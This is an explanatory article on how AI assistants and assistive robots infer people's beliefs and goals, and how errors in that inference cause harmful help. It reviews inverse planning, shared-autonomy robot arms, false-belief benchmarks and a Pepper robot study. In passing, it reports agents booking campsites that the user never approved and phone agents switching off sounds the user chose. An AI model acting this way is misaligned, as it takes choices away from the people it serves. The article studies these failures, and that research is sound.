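# How errors in an AI's model of a person's beliefs turn into harmful help

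## How an assistant infers what a person believes, and the ways it can be wrong

Belief attribution is an assistant's estimate of what a person takes to be true. A machine that only carries out orders can often do without it, but an assistant that acts without being asked, such as a care robot that reminds someone to take a tablet, needs it because the usefulness of its help depends on what the person already knows and is trying to do. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the wider ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states and to predict behaviour from them. Premack and Woodruff made the phrase famous in 1978 when they asked whether the chimpanzee has "a theory of mind". In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) take the "a" literally and hold that theories of mind come in different versions. An adult's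 version can represent false beliefs, meaning things a person takes to be true that are not, while a three-year-old's may not. A machine's version can also have gaps.

The usual test for false-belief understanding is a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. Anyone who can represent a false belief expects Sally to look in the basket. An assistant must predict this and also decide whether to tell her the marble has moved. An intervention is anything an assistant does, without being asked, to change what a person believes or does, or what happens to them. An unneeded intervention is a false alarm, and failing to intervene when someone needed it is a miss.

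Goal inference means estimating what a person is trying to achieve from what they do or say. It gets confused with belief attribution because beliefs and goals can explain the same behaviour. If Sally returns after Anne has moved her marble to a box and walks straight to the box, she may have seen Anne move it, or she may want something else in the box. Many failures that look like mistakes about belief turn out to be mistakes about goals, interests or feelings, which need a different remedy. A person with a false belief may need to be told a fact, but if the assistant has misread the person's goal, it mostly needs to stop what it is doing.

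### Inverse planning

Planning goes from mental states to actions: given these beliefs and this goal, what is the sensible thing to do? Bayesian inverse planning goes the other way. The assistant lists candidate pairs of belief and goal. For each pair it works out how likely a sensible person would be to behave as this person just did, and it weights the answer by how plausible the pair was beforehand:

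P(belief, goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the assistant finishes by dividing each product by the sum of all the products. The last factor is the prior, and the one before it is the likelihood. The likelihood rests on a psychological assumption that Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, call the principle of rationality, which is roughly that people pursue their goals efficiently, given what they believe.

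Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested a full version in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), using animations of a hungry student. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks serve his campus, but there are only two parking spots. From his office he can see only the near spot, where the Korean truck is parked. He walks past it and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Onlookers judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

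The model reaches the same reading by multiplying four terms: the prior over beliefs, desires and situations, the chance of each view given where the student stands, the change in his beliefs that the view produces, and the chance of his next step given those beliefs and his tastes. It assumes that he usually takes the best step available and occasionally a worse one. Across 73 scenarios, its output correlated at 0.91 with people's ratings of what he wanted and at 0.78 with their ratings of what he believed. Baker and colleagues also ran a simpler model in which the student always knows which trucks are there. That model could not predict the belief ratings (a correlation of −0.02), and its correlation with the desire ratings fell to 0.72. Leaving false beliefs out of a model therefore also makes it worse at inferring goals. These figures measure agreement with other onlookers, since the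 student was an animation and had no real beliefs.

In a second experiment, the onlookers could not see the food carts and had to infer each cart's location from the walker's path. They succeeded, and the model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.91. This result may matter more for an assistant than the first, because a person's actions are evidence about the world as well as about the person. An assistant with incomplete information can learn from those actions, as long as its model allows for the person to know something the assistant does not.

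### Why behaviour alone is not enough

A mistaken belief and an unusual goal can produce the same behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a walker who takes the long way round to a vegetarian café. She may have wanted noodles and not known that a nearby noodle shop was closed. She may have avoided the short route because it passes a doughnut shop and she doesn't trust herself to walk by it. Or she may not have been paying much attention. What her route shows about her preferences depends on what she believed. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, her route suggests that she likes noodles a good deal, but otherwise it is no evidence either way.

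Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing a person for longer does not separate what they want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which covers everything between wanting and doing, including mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, such as one that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem either, because someone who pursues a goal competently behaves just like someone who pursues the opposite goal and gets every choice backwards, and the second description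 is hardly more complicated than the first.

So the observer has to make assumptions about what people tend to want or how they tend to go wrong, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. In inverse planning, the prior and the principle of rationality supply them. People share many such assumptions and often agree about when someone is being irrational, which makes the theorem less of an obstacle. It still means that an assistant cannot become certain about a person by observation alone. Asking helps, but an answer is also behaviour, and it is informative only if people mostly say what they believe.

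### The pill box

Suppose a woman lives with a care robot. According to the robot's record, she is due a tablet this morning. She opens her pill box, closes it without taking the tablet, and says she is finished. The robot's model contains three explanations, with the following invented but plausible numbers.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of what she did | Product | Posterior | Posterior if the model omits (b) |
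|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) She wrongly thinks she has taken it | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| (b) She knows her doctor stopped it, and the robot's record is out of date | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.44 | – |
| (c) She will take it later | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The products add up to 0.41, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors. Only under (a) does the woman have a false belief. Under (b) she is right and the robot's database is wrong, and under (c) nobody is wrong about the tablet, but the robot doesn't know her plans. The odds of forgetfulness over a changed prescription were five to two before she touched the box and ten to nine afterwards. Her action favours the changed prescription by a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, because a woman whose doctor has stopped the drug would nearly always shut the box and say she was finished, while a woman who merely thinks she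 has had her tablet might notice it and stop to wonder.

If the designer had treated the medication record as simply true, explanation (b) would drop out, and the same arithmetic would give forgetfulness a probability of 0.20/0.23, or 0.87. The robot would be more confident only because explanation (b) was left out, since it would have learned nothing new about the woman.

A model is misspecified if its assumptions leave out the true explanation, and more data can make it worse. Suppose she does the same thing the next morning, for the same reason and with the same likelihoods. The full model now assigns 0.66 to the changed prescription and 0.33 to forgetfulness, while the model without (b) assigns 0.96 to forgetfulness. At 0.96, a firm reminder seems caring, but if the woman gives in, she takes a drug that her doctor withdrew. At 0.49, the right action depends on how harmful each kind of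 mistake would be, and whether to trust that figure depends on how often such forecasts come true.

More careful calculation would not have prevented the robot's error. According to *Who Knows What* (2026), behaviour constrains the competing explanations in models of this family once someone has specified the relevant variables. Software can do part of that specification. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that proposes a model for the situation and keeps adjusting it, instead of relying on a fixed one. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) tried a simpler method with language models, adding to the prompt a structured list of the kinds of things the assistant does not know about the user, such as the user's physical circumstances and inner life. Models from five families then asked clarifying questions where information was missing, and gave less harmful advice. Such a list cannot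 supply the changed prescription, but it does allow for something the designer failed to think of.

### Where the errors come from

In the pill box example, the assistant's record is stale, so it mistakes a true belief for a false one and over-corrects, rejecting or "fixing" something the person had right. But the assistant can't avoid errors by always trusting the person, because sometimes the person's information is out of date or wrong. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a programmer who sees an error message about a missing module, concludes that the package is not installed, and asks a coding agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it achieves nothing. They also annotated real coding sessions and found that about 47% of users' instructions were incomplete or incorrect for the task. The agents noticed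 and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases; mostly they followed the instruction or did no more than ask for clarification. The share of instructions that involved outright false beliefs must be lower than 47%, because an instruction can be incomplete without the person believing anything false.

An assistant can also have the facts right but be wrong about which of them the person knows. If it assumes Sally knows too little, it tells her that the marble has moved when she watched it happen through the window. If it assumes she knows everything it knows, it leaves out things she needs to be told or uses terms she can't understand. Psychologists call the human form of this second mistake the curse of knowledge. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), a review of work on misunderstanding, classifies it as overestimated common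 ground, the mistaken belief that both sides share some background. The review distinguishes this from failing to consider the other person's viewpoint when that viewpoint is available.

Adults can readily assume that someone else knows what they themselves know. In *Naïve epistemics*, Bio and Khemlani gave people puzzles about a scavenger hunt. In one, Taylor is in the study and the library is locked. Taylor knows that if there is a globe in the library, the password is "pear", and there is a globe in the library. It follows that the password is "pear", but nothing suggests that Taylor knows it. Participants nevertheless wrote conclusions like "Taylor knows that the password is pear", which Bio and Khemlani call omniscience errors, on 44% of trials in the first experiment. That figure includes easier versions in which the character was in the right room; with the room locked, the rate was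 33%. Bio and Khemlani propose that people build one mental model of the situation, label it "Taylor's knowledge", and then add the new fact to it because keeping two models is hard work. Telling participants that the character did not know about the object reduced the rate to 27%, and to 17% in a follow-up. Part of the effect came from the method, in which people assembled answers from ready-made phrases, some of them about knowing and believing. When participants typed freely, the rate was 13%. Human judgements used to train or check an assistant's model of what people know will therefore probably contain some of this error.

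The same fault shows up in AI agents' reports. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, had eight current models carry out long research and business tasks for a scripted requester who saw only the final message. Of 480 replies, 54% were unusable, and the best model failed on 30%. One reply credited a finding to "R07", a label for a paper that the agent had read during its work and the requester had never seen. Most of the failures were of this sort, and they leave the requester with finished work that they must go back and ask about. After three or more rounds of tool use, the failure rate rose to 70%. A second language model judged the replies, and it agreed with the majority of five human annotators about as well as the individual annotators did.

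Whether models show a curse of knowledge depends a good deal on the test. Yongsatianchot (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, found no distortion when GPT-5 did a task on which people's own knowledge distorts their judgement of someone else's belief. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as fictional characters and told them what each character could hear or understand. Eleven open-weight models revealed things the character had not heard at a rate 72 percentage points above guessing, although most of them correctly said what the character could perceive when asked separately. Five of six proprietary models rarely did so, but changes to the prompt's layout and wording pushed two of the six up to 13 and 21 points. The size of the effect may not carry over from fictional characters to users. The gap between correctly saying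 what someone knows and speaking accordingly probably does, since Jiang and colleagues' agents, which came from several leading laboratories, showed a very similar gap.

An assistant can also make mistakes because its model of how people reason is wrong. The simplest inverse planners assume that a person plans perfectly and makes only small errors in carrying out the plan. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, built one in which a person may pursue a garbled version of the goal for a while, plan only a few steps ahead, or do something other than what they intended. A person can make any of these mistakes without having a false belief about their surroundings.

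One test scene is a maze with coloured gems behind locked doors. A player who wants the red gem uses a key on the first door when she should have collected two more keys beforehand, and gets stuck at the next. People watching inferred that she wanted the red gem as soon as she opened the first door, and so did the new model. The older kind of model rated the yellow gem as more likely, because it was the only one she could still reach without a key. An assistant relying on that model would bring her the wrong gem. In another scene, a player stacks lettered blocks to read "paer". People took this for a misspelt "pear", while the older model rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves from there. Across all scenes, the new model's goal estimates correlated with human ones at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks. In the maze, however, simpler models did slightly better on scenes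 where the only mistakes were stray movements.

The pill-box table omits slips of this kind. The woman might know that she has not had her tablet and have shut the lid out of habit. Her saying that she is finished counts against this reading but does not rule it out. If she did shut it out of habit, telling her that she is wrong to think she has taken the tablet would correct a belief she does not hold, and pointing at the box would be enough. The 2021 model would not have solved the problem of the robot's stale record, however, because it assumes that the person and the observer share one model of the environment.

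Lapses can be systematic too. Evans and colleagues ran their model on a walker who ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because it allows for people who overvalue whatever is close at hand. A model that doesn't allow for this infers that she prefers doughnuts, and an assistant built on it would presumably offer her more of them.

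The remaining error is to misread a person's goal or emotion when nobody's beliefs are at fault. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) describes phone agents asked to cut distractions while the user reads. The agents switch off background sounds that the user had set up deliberately, treating them as another distraction, and fail to switch them back on. An assistant infers emotions from the same sort of evidence, so it can misread those too. A curt reply may come from someone who is upset or from someone about to miss a train. Comforting the second person is a false alarm that takes up time they don't have.

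### What makes the help harmful

An assistant that correctly infers a person's false belief must still decide whether to act on it. Many false beliefs never get in anyone's way, and an assistant that corrected all of them would be unbearable, even if it was always right. *MindHelper* (2026) sets tasks for household robots in which a man named David is wrong about where the apple is. The robot is meant to stay silent until his mistake stops him from finding it, and only then fetch the apple from the refrigerator.

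The same wrong guess can cause more than one kind of harm. The most obvious is direct damage, as with the withdrawn drug. Another is the loss of a choice that belonged to the person. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggests that it could book campsites automatically whenever a place comes free, and the user never agrees. With only that suggestion in memory, all three agents in the test booked. Even if the campsite was a good one, the user did not get to decide, because the agents treated the assistant's suggestion as the user's wish.

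Undoing the help also takes effort. The reader with the background sounds has to notice the silence, work out what caused it and find the setting again. In the simulated building task of *MindZero* (2026), a helper that commits early to the wrong goal can incur a large penalty when it later changes its estimate, because everything it moved is now in the wrong place. Waiting for certainty is also a problem, because help that comes at the end is of little use.

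Harm to trust is harder to see, and it may occur even when the assistant has made no mistake. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 working adults in the United States to imagine preparing a client presentation and getting help from a colleague or ChatGPT, either on request or unasked. Unrequested help felt more threatening to people's sense of their own competence, which lowered their willingness to accept it and their expected future use of the tool. In a second study, with 571 people, an AI system that only offered to help was not significantly less threatening than one that did the work without asking. These scenarios were imagined, and people may well react differently to a tool they use every day. But the scenarios didn't mention the assistant misjudging anyone, so the loss of goodwill that Harari and Amir measured comes from stepping in unasked,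 before any error about the person's beliefs adds to it.

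## Assistive robots that misread a person's goal or knowledge

Nearly one million American adults with physical disabilities need help eating, according to *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020). A robot arm mounted on a wheelchair could let some of them eat without a carer, but it is hard to steer. The arm may have seven joints while a joystick has two axes, so the user often has to press a button to change which part of the arm the stick controls. Shared autonomy makes this easier by combining the person's input with the machine's own actions. The machine infers what the person is reaching for, usually with some form of inverse planning, and moves the arm based on that guess while the person is still steering.

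Most mistakes in shared autonomy are about the person's goals. Mistakes about beliefs arise when the person misunderstands the controls or has lost track of where things are. The evidence on both comes from laboratories and simulators. Of the 138 people in five user studies of these systems, 98 took part in a single experiment with three coloured balls, 12 played a video game and 28 steered a robot arm. None of the studies took place in a home or a care setting.

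### Confident help towards the wrong object

The simplest design, predict-then-blend, picks the likeliest goal and helps with that goal alone. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, wrote it as a formula:

robot's next position = (1 − α)U + αP

U is the position the person's input specifies, P is the position the robot predicts the person would want next, and α, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share of control. A timid robot raises α as it becomes more confident but stops at a ceiling, so it never takes over completely. An aggressive robot takes over as soon as its confidence passes a threshold.

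Eight students tried both versions. They steered the robot's arm by moving their own, and always had to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. In half the trials, Dragan and Srinivasa told the robot which object that was. In the other half, the robot assumed that the student wanted whichever object was closer to the position they were asking for. At the start this was the wrong object, so the arm moved towards it while the student reached for the other. The robot switched to the right object only once the student had reached far enough for that object to be the closer one.

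The student's path provided evidence against the guess much earlier, because someone heading for the far object soon takes a route that would be a detour on the way to the near one. Dragan and Srinivasa later ran a second predictor over the recorded movements. For each object, it added the shortest remaining route to the distance already covered and compared the total with the shortest route from the start. The more the total exceeded that shortest route, the less probability it gave the object. This predictor was right for significantly more of each movement than the nearest-object rule, even after allowing for the disadvantage that the far target gave that rule. But if two objects are in line, someone who wobbles on the way to the nearer one appears to be heading for the farther. Some students also moved one joint at a time, and a model based on path length can mistake that habit for evidence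 about the goal.

A task took about 28 seconds on average, and wrong guesses added 30 seconds. The robot was wrong half the time in this experiment, and the aggressive version was 19 seconds slower overall than the timid one. When the robot was right on difficult grasps, every student finished faster with the aggressive version. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive help saves time overall if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. At that break-even point, one confident mistake loses about as much time as five confident successes save. This ratio is rough because only eight students took part.

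The students could usually recover because they saw the arm going the wrong way and pushed against it. This lowered the robot's confidence, and the arm began to follow them again. But when aggressive help put the robot in charge, students moved less precisely, which made their goal harder to predict. A few followed the robot's motion without realising that they had lost control. They were happy because the robot was doing what they wanted, but a person who followed a mistaken robot in the same way would appear to agree with it.

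In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, a two-page account of the same study, Dragan and Srinivasa also report that users who had seen the robot make mistakes no longer trusted the aggressive version and could not tell from its movements whether it was right.

### Helping before the goal is clear

A predict-then-blend robot gives little or no help while it is unsure. Often it could do more. If a canteen and a cup stand side by side at the far end of a table, moving the arm forward is useful whichever of them the person wants. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, built a robot that uses this. For each possible goal g and each move a, it estimates Q_g(a), the cost of making that move now and then finishing the task if g is the goal. It weights the costs by b(g), the current probability of each goal, and looks for the move with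 the lowest total:

expected cost of move a = Σ b(g) × Q_g(a)

The method also penalizes moves that depart from the person's latest command. When the hand is midway between two equally likely objects, no move helps with both, so the person's input determines the motion. The method is called hindsight optimization because the calculation assumes that the true goal will be known right after the next move. Under that assumption, the robot gains nothing by asking about the goal or by making a move just to see how the person reacts.

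The robot built by Javdani and colleagues updates its probabilities from the person's inputs and ignores where the arm has gone. If it used the arm's movement as well, a robot that had drifted towards the canteen would treat its own drift as evidence that the person wanted the canteen, and would drift further.

Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, once each with hindsight optimization and once each with predict-then-blend. They were significantly faster with hindsight optimization and gave significantly less input, but they did not like it better, and one said it seemed to have a mind of its own. When asked on a seven-point scale whether they would want to use each system, they gave blending 4.9 and hindsight optimization 4.1. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization), the average was 2.9. Neither result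 was statistically significant, so the preference for blending is a trend at most, but it surprised Javdani and colleagues because the participants recognised that hindsight optimization was quicker.

The recorded movements suggest why some participants preferred blending. These participants often pushed against the arm. For one of them, Javdani and colleagues calculated what the robot would have done if it had been certain of the goal, and the participant's inputs would still sometimes have opposed it. So the robot could identify the right object but misjudge how the person wanted to reach it, and better goal inference would not fix that. A sign of this problem is that the person keeps resisting after the robot has correctly identified the object.

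Participants who liked the new method had changed how they steered, letting the arm move mostly on its own and nudging it when it needed correcting. The robot's model doesn't account for this change because it assumes that people steer as if they had no help.

Dragan and Srinivasa cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries, who are among the intended users of assistive arms, preferred manual control to the autonomous mode. Javdani and colleagues point out that the two modes took about equally long in that study, so keeping control didn't slow the participants down. Participants in Javdani and colleagues' own study also tended to prefer keeping control, even though it did slow them down.

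### When the user changes their mind

A robot can infer a person's goal correctly and still be wrong later because the goal has changed. Jeon and colleagues encountered this problem with a joystick whose meaning changes during the task. At first, pushing left or right chooses between objects. Once the robot is confident about the object, the same movements adjust the grasp, for instance from the top of a cup to its side. A neural network called a decoder learns these meanings from demonstrations. The robot then blends the decoded input with its own movement towards each goal, weighted by that goal's probability.

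In the test, simulated users faced two coffee cups. Each user deliberately moved towards one cup for a while and then tried to reach the other. Those who switched late got stuck, because the robot still attributed the first goal to them and kept the arm near the first cup. By then the joystick only adjusted the grasp, so they could not use it to send the arm to the other cup. Dragan and Srinivasa's students could show the robot its mistake by pushing against it, but these users had no way to do so, because the robot's confidence in the first goal had changed what their inputs did.

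Jeon and colleagues' remedy adds a term to the decoder's training. Ordinary training minimises the difference between decoded and demonstrated movements. The extra term rewards entropy, which here measures how evenly the possible joystick inputs are spread over the goals. A decoder that leaves no route to one of the cups scores badly, even when the robot's estimate rules that cup out. With this term, the simulated users could change cups. Ten able-bodied students later used the joystick on a real arm to cut tofu and to dip a marshmallow in icing and rice. They were fastest when they had both the learned joystick and the robot's assistance towards likely goals, but the researchers did not ask any of them to change goals partway through. The evidence for both the trap and its remedy therefore comes from simulated users, some of whom controlled a real arm.

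The problem can also occur when the joystick doesn't change. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, analyzed hindsight optimization as a system that the user has to operate. They found that its memory of the user's goal can grow without limit, because the robot stores the logarithm of each goal's probability and every input adds to the total. If the user pursues one goal for some time and then switches, they have to put in about as much effort again before the robot infers the new goal.

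In an invented example with two goals, each input triples the odds of the goal it points to. After twenty inputs towards the canteen, the odds are about 3.5 billion to one. A user who then decides on the cup needs twenty inputs to bring the odds back to even. Aronson and Short propose multiplying the stored logarithms by a number k, slightly below 1, before each update. With k = 0.8, the odds in this example can never exceed 243 to one, and the cup becomes the likelier goal at the user's fourth input, however long they had been heading for the canteen. But if the user rests their hand for a while, the odds drift back towards even, and the robot may stop helping with a goal it had identified correctly. Aronson and Short's paper is purely mathematical, and they have not tried the change on users.

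Aronson and Short also worked out which movements a user can produce at all. In a simplified setting without obstacles, the possible movements depend on whether the arm is inside the area that a rubber band stretched around all the goals would enclose. If the arm is outside, the robot moves it inside, whatever the user does. Once the arm is inside, it goes to the average position of the goals, weighted by their probabilities, and the user's inputs shift that average. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control. A user who wants to pull the arm back from the table, perhaps because a child has reached across, can't do it. Pulling back is not on the robot's list of goals, so the robot treats the pull as weak evidence about which object the user wants.

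The model is misspecified, and more input from the user would not correct it. The analysis omits the penalty that the 2015 system puts on departing from the user's command, which gives the user some direct control. As a further safeguard, the robot can check how well the best goal on the list explains what the person is doing, and give up full control of the arm if even that goal explains it badly.

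### When the person is wrong about the controls

A person who knows what they want can still steer badly if they misunderstand what the controls do. Most goal predictors treat the resulting movements as random slips. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume instead that the movements make sense given what the person believes, even if those beliefs are false. For example, someone who thinks a vehicle stops as soon as they release the key will brake too late every time.

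The method first watches the person do tasks whose goals it already knows. It assumes that in situation s they choose action a with a probability that depends on Q(s, a), the value they expect from it:

P(a | s) ∝ exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = average of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] over the situations s′ that the person believes may follow

R is the reward for the known task, V is the value of carrying on from the next situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Reddy and colleagues take the reward as given and solve for what the person thinks will follow, whereas ordinary methods solve for the reward using the situations that really follow. The algorithm searches for the beliefs that make the observed actions most likely while keeping the second equation true.

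In the second stage, the machine helps the person with a task without knowing the final goal. For each input from the person, it uses what it has learned about their beliefs to infer where they expect to be a moment later, then carries out the action that actually leads there.

In the simplest simulation, a user moved around a grid of 49 squares with scrambled arrow keys, so that "left" might mean "down". The algorithm recovered the user's beliefs well if the scrambling was the same everywhere, and less well if it varied from square to square. It did better after watching more tasks. In another simulation, the user believed that the keys set the speed directly and that nothing had inertia. Without help, this user swung back and forth around the target or left the screen. The algorithm recovered both beliefs, and with its help the user mostly went straight to the target.

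Reddy and colleagues also tested how much a user's false beliefs distort goal inference. A standard method that assumed the simulated user understood the controls inferred the wrong goals. The same method inferred the right goals when it used a learned model of the user's beliefs. Learning beliefs and goals together worked better than chance, but much worse than first learning the beliefs from tasks with known goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives a reason to expect this gap.

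Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires three engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. Without help, they crashed often and steered as though gravity were weaker than it was. The algorithm inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. With its help, they landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Agreement with the same statement without the word "intended" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not a significant change.

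Reddy and colleagues give two reasons the players may not have had the false belief at all. First, several beliefs can fit the same actions equally well. After observing only one task, the algorithm can even infer that the person thinks every key leads straight to the target. Training on several tasks prevents this, and assuming that the person's beliefs are close to the real physics can also help. Second, the players may have understood the game perfectly but planned with a simplified version of it because they could not calculate fast enough. Slow reactions would produce much the same behavior.

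The help slowed the spacecraft by 30% on average, which would be useful to a player with any of these problems. The better landings therefore do not show that the attribution was right. A simple test would be to pause the game and ask players where the spacecraft will be in two seconds. Players with the false belief should get it wrong, unlike players who are only slow.

In the game it hardly matters which explanation is true, but it could matter on a real robot arm. Suppose one unit of joystick movement moves the arm two centimetres, but the robot thinks the user believes it moves the arm one. The robot therefore halves every command. This works for a user who does have that belief, but a user who understands the joystick pushes half a unit to move the arm one centimetre, and the robot over-corrects, moving it only half a centimetre. That user will probably learn to push twice as hard. If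 the robot keeps learning from these inputs, it sees a full unit of movement for every centimetre the user wants, which is what it expects from someone with the mistaken belief.

Reddy and colleagues avoided this loop by training only on unassisted play. They also assumed that a user's beliefs stay the same, which they considered reasonable for someone who has practised but still finds the controls unintuitive. This assumption is less reasonable for a beginner, whose beliefs about the joystick may change within minutes.

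### Telling people what they have missed

Robots can also estimate where a person believes things are. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated house with a scenario called "Parents are Out!". A person leaves a tidy house, and most of its contents are moved while they are away. They come back and walk quickly through the rooms with a robot following. The robot keeps two maps, one of where it has seen things and one of where it thinks the person believes them to be. Both maps start from the tidy house. Whenever the robot sees the person, it estimates which objects were in their view and updates the map of the person's beliefs. If it loses sight of them, it estimates their likely route and adds what they would have seen on the way.

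The robot's estimates of where the person believed objects to be were off by about 36 centimetres on average, and more than a third of that error came from the simulator. This result is impressive, but the task was easier because the simulated person notices everything in view. A real person may walk past the kitchen counter while reading a message on their phone and not see that the bread knife is now there. The robot infers gaze direction from the person's hips and shoulders, so it can't tell that they are looking at the phone. It would conclude that they know about the knife and fail to tell them. It also assumes that only walls block a person's view.

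When the person opens the drawer where the knife used to be, they clearly believe it is still there. The robot doesn't use this evidence because it estimates the person's beliefs only from what they could have seen. An inverse planner would also use their actions.

Kolb and colleagues then had the robot decide what to mention. It listed the objects whose location the person seemed to be wrong about and asked a language model which of them mattered for an activity, such as making a sandwich. When the model was asked about one object at a time and told to reason first, 77% of the objects it chose were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. When it was given the whole list at once, it found 86% of the relevant objects, but only 56% of its choices were relevant. Kolb and colleagues prefer the first method because they expect useless notifications to bother people more than missing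 ones. That seems right for sandwich ingredients, but it would not be right for a pan left on a hot stove.

These percentages come from nine activities at six points in a single simulated episode, scored against a handmade list of which objects matter for which activity. They therefore measure whether the language model can identify the objects relevant to an activity, not whether the person had really lost track of them. Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot but give no figures for those runs.

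Choosing when to help is a separate problem. In MindPower, an earlier benchmark with 590 examples of people with false beliefs or unstated goals, a model watches a complete video and then says what a robot should do. *MindHelper* builds on this by having the robot watch events in a simulated home as they happen and decide when to step in, as in the case of David and the apple. It measures how often each system stepped in at the right moment, stayed silent when nobody needed help, and completed the task.

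| System | Stepped in when needed | Silent when not needed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 86.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| OneThinker | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 14.4% |

OneThinker always avoided giving unneeded help because it never did anything. It would still score 50% on an average of the first two columns. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer the newest models, and their successors may do better. But the pattern is useful for judging such systems, because a robot that has noticed nothing can look tactful.

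MindClaw, the system built for the benchmark, also misses about 64% of the occasions when someone needs its help. It does better than the others partly because, like Kolb and colleagues' robot, it stores what is true separately from what each person believes. Without the table of beliefs, it completed no tasks and failed to start acting in 76% of the cases where it should have. The full version still completes far fewer tasks than it notices, so even a robot that steps in at the right moment often cannot complete the task.

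### When the robot is right and people do not believe it

A robot may fail to help even when it correctly infers what a person believes and acts on that inference at the right time. In *Can You Handle The Truth?* (2025), Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues had 98 people at the University of Manchester work with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Each participant watched a red, a green and a blue ball go into three boxes and then left the room to fill in a questionnaire. While they were out, the experimenter swapped two of the balls. Participants then asked Pepper for the balls in a secret order, which Pepper had to work out, and Pepper pointed to the boxes.

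Pepper went along with whatever 48 of the participants believed and corrected the other 50. For example, a participant might ask for the green ball and insist that it was in the middle box. Pepper inferred that the participant had a false belief, explained that the ball had moved, and pointed to another box. Pepper was right, but 42 of the 50 rejected the correction, so it ended up with the wrong order, just as it did when it complied.

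Hellou and colleagues expected people to trust the correcting robot more and to see it as warmer and more competent. They found no difference in any of these, or in how far people credited the robot with a mind. The eight participants who accepted the correction did think the robot was more socially attuned, though perhaps they accepted it because they already thought so. Eight people are too few to show much about what happens to trust when people take a robot's advice and find it was right. Groups of about fifty are also too small to reveal a modest difference reliably. The study does show that most people in this situation preferred their own memory to the robot's word.

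The participants had good reason to doubt the robot. They had watched the balls go into the boxes and did not know about the swap, and a confused robot is a more likely explanation than an experimenter secretly moving things. Looking in the box would have shown them whether the robot was right, but the rules did not allow it, and Hellou and colleagues excluded one participant who opened the boxes early. In a kitchen, a person who doubts the robot can taste the sugar to make sure it isn't salt, so people at home may be easier to convince than these participants were, though this has yet to be tested.

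When a person and a robot understand a situation differently, the robot's plan may make no sense to the person. Planning researchers call the general problem model reconciliation, in which the robot tries to supply the facts that would explain its plan. Hellou and colleagues describe one such planner for a robot and a person cooking pasta together. It detects when the person's beliefs differ from the actual state of the kitchen. They note that work of this kind has relied heavily on simulated interactions.

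In these systems, reconciliation usually means that the person changes their mind, because the designers have given the robot the correct picture. In the pill-box example, however, the robot needed correcting. Kolb and colleagues allow for this possibility by measuring the errors in the robot's own map separately, because a robot with a bad map may misinform people.

A robot can make itself easier to correct by giving the evidence for its claim. If it says "Your chart from March lists a morning tablet" rather than "You have forgotten your tablet", the woman can more easily answer that her doctor has since stopped it. Pepper could likewise have said when the balls moved and offered to open the box. Reddy and colleagues' method instead turns each command into one that has the effect the person expected, without trying to change the person's belief. That suits a joystick, where the user only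 cares where the arm goes. It would work badly for the tablet, because the woman would never learn that she and the robot disagreed.

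## Recommender systems that misread what a click or a search means

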